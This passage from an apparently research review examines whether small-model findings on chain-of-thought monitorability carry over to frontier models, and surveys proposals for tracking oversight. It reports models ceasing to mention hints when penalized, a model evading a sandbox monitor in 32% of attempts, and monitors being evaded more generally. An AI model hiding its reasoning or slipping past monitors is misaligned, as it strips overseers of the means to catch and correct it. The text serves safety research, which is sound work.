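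| Penalizing only the answer changes the trace | Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters stopped mentioning hints or scripts | Redwood Research considers it very plausible, without a controlled test | Plausible, size unknown |
| Outcome rewards make traces mix languages or become unreadable | Llama switched from Ukrainian to English, but a larger Qwen model kept to Greek | R1-Zero mixed languages, o3 developed strange wording, and most Claude traces stayed readable | No reliable prediction |
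| Misconduct is harder to hide when it requires written reasoning | Xin's models needed written steps for four or more swaps | Astra solves much harder problems without a trace than earlier models did | Principle transfers, but to fewer tasks |
| Reinforcement learning lowers controllability | OLMo's score fell by more than a factor of ten | OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning can raise it | Direction does not transfer |
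| Traces are less open about preferences that come from tools | All 15 of Gema and colleagues' open models showed it, including five with at least 284 billion parameters | The study covered no closed models | Direction likely, size unpredictable |
| An information reward makes traces more useful to a monitor | Recall on a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.4% to 37.4% | Anwar and colleagues tested no closed models | Unknown |

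None of these conclusions applies to monitorability scores. A recall of 37.4% on one Qwen model and one set of Python exercises can't be used to estimate how many hacks a monitor would catch in Astra.

### What hidden traces prevent

Outsiders could settle some of these questions by running the same test on small and frontier models, but developers withhold most frontier traces. Summaries of the traces are a poor substitute because they may omit the odd word or passing remark that a researcher is looking for.

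Some tests would require more than reading the traces. Xin's method requires writing a false step into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue from it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer would have to provide a way to do it or run the test itself. Training experiments require even more access, since an outsider can't add a penalty to a frontier model's training run and compare the result with a copy trained without the penalty.

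Developers of closed models often don't disclose how large the models are either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it gets right. On open mixture-of-experts models of known size, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. Outsiders who want to plot monitorability against size therefore have only a rough estimate of size, and often no measurement of monitorability.

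### Proposals for measurement and access

The AI Security Institute set out its main proposals in a May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The report draws on interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, governments, nonprofit organizations and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Its central conclusion is that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems, such as reasoning in readable text, that are likely to erode unless developers act.

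The report recommends that developers track, publish and forecast changes in these properties. In a post about the report, Taylor gives two examples: how much a model can do without writing anything, and how well it can get past monitors. A developer that relies on such a property to argue that a model is safe should say so and estimate whether the property will still hold for the next model, because otherwise the argument could "silently expire".

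Developers should also keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and these should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training. One example would be a trace monitor that never affects the reward. The report further recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behavior. Developers could later use these logs to check whether a small-model result had predicted what happened.

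UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists questions on which the experts disagreed, including some that directly affect whether results carry over to frontier models. One is whether models will come to reason in internal states instead of text. If they do, experiments on written traces will reveal little about them. The experts also disagreed on whether staged temptations to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, and on whether training a model to be open carries over to real use. UK AISI adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the relevant properties.

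UK AISI has since begun to track some of these changes itself, in tests of frontier models before their release, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the results from December. An outside body can therefore get enough access to measure changes at the frontier and publish them. But the limits on that access also affect readers. The newest model in the sandbox test, which succeeded undetected in 32% of its attempts, appears only under the code name DERWENT, and the institute does not say who developed it. Other researchers therefore can't connect that figure to anything known about the model's training.

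The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI systems. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider monitorability when making development decisions, which would require measuring it before those decisions as well as on the finished model.

Published scores would be most useful for judging transfer if developers ran the same tests on open models. OpenAI has released its monitorability evaluations, so outsiders can run them on open models and compare the trends with what developers report. A developer could go further by training a small model with its frontier methods, publishing a prediction for the large model, and then testing that prediction. OpenAI came close to this when it compared models whose pretraining compute varied 100-fold, but it had only one training run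 at each size.
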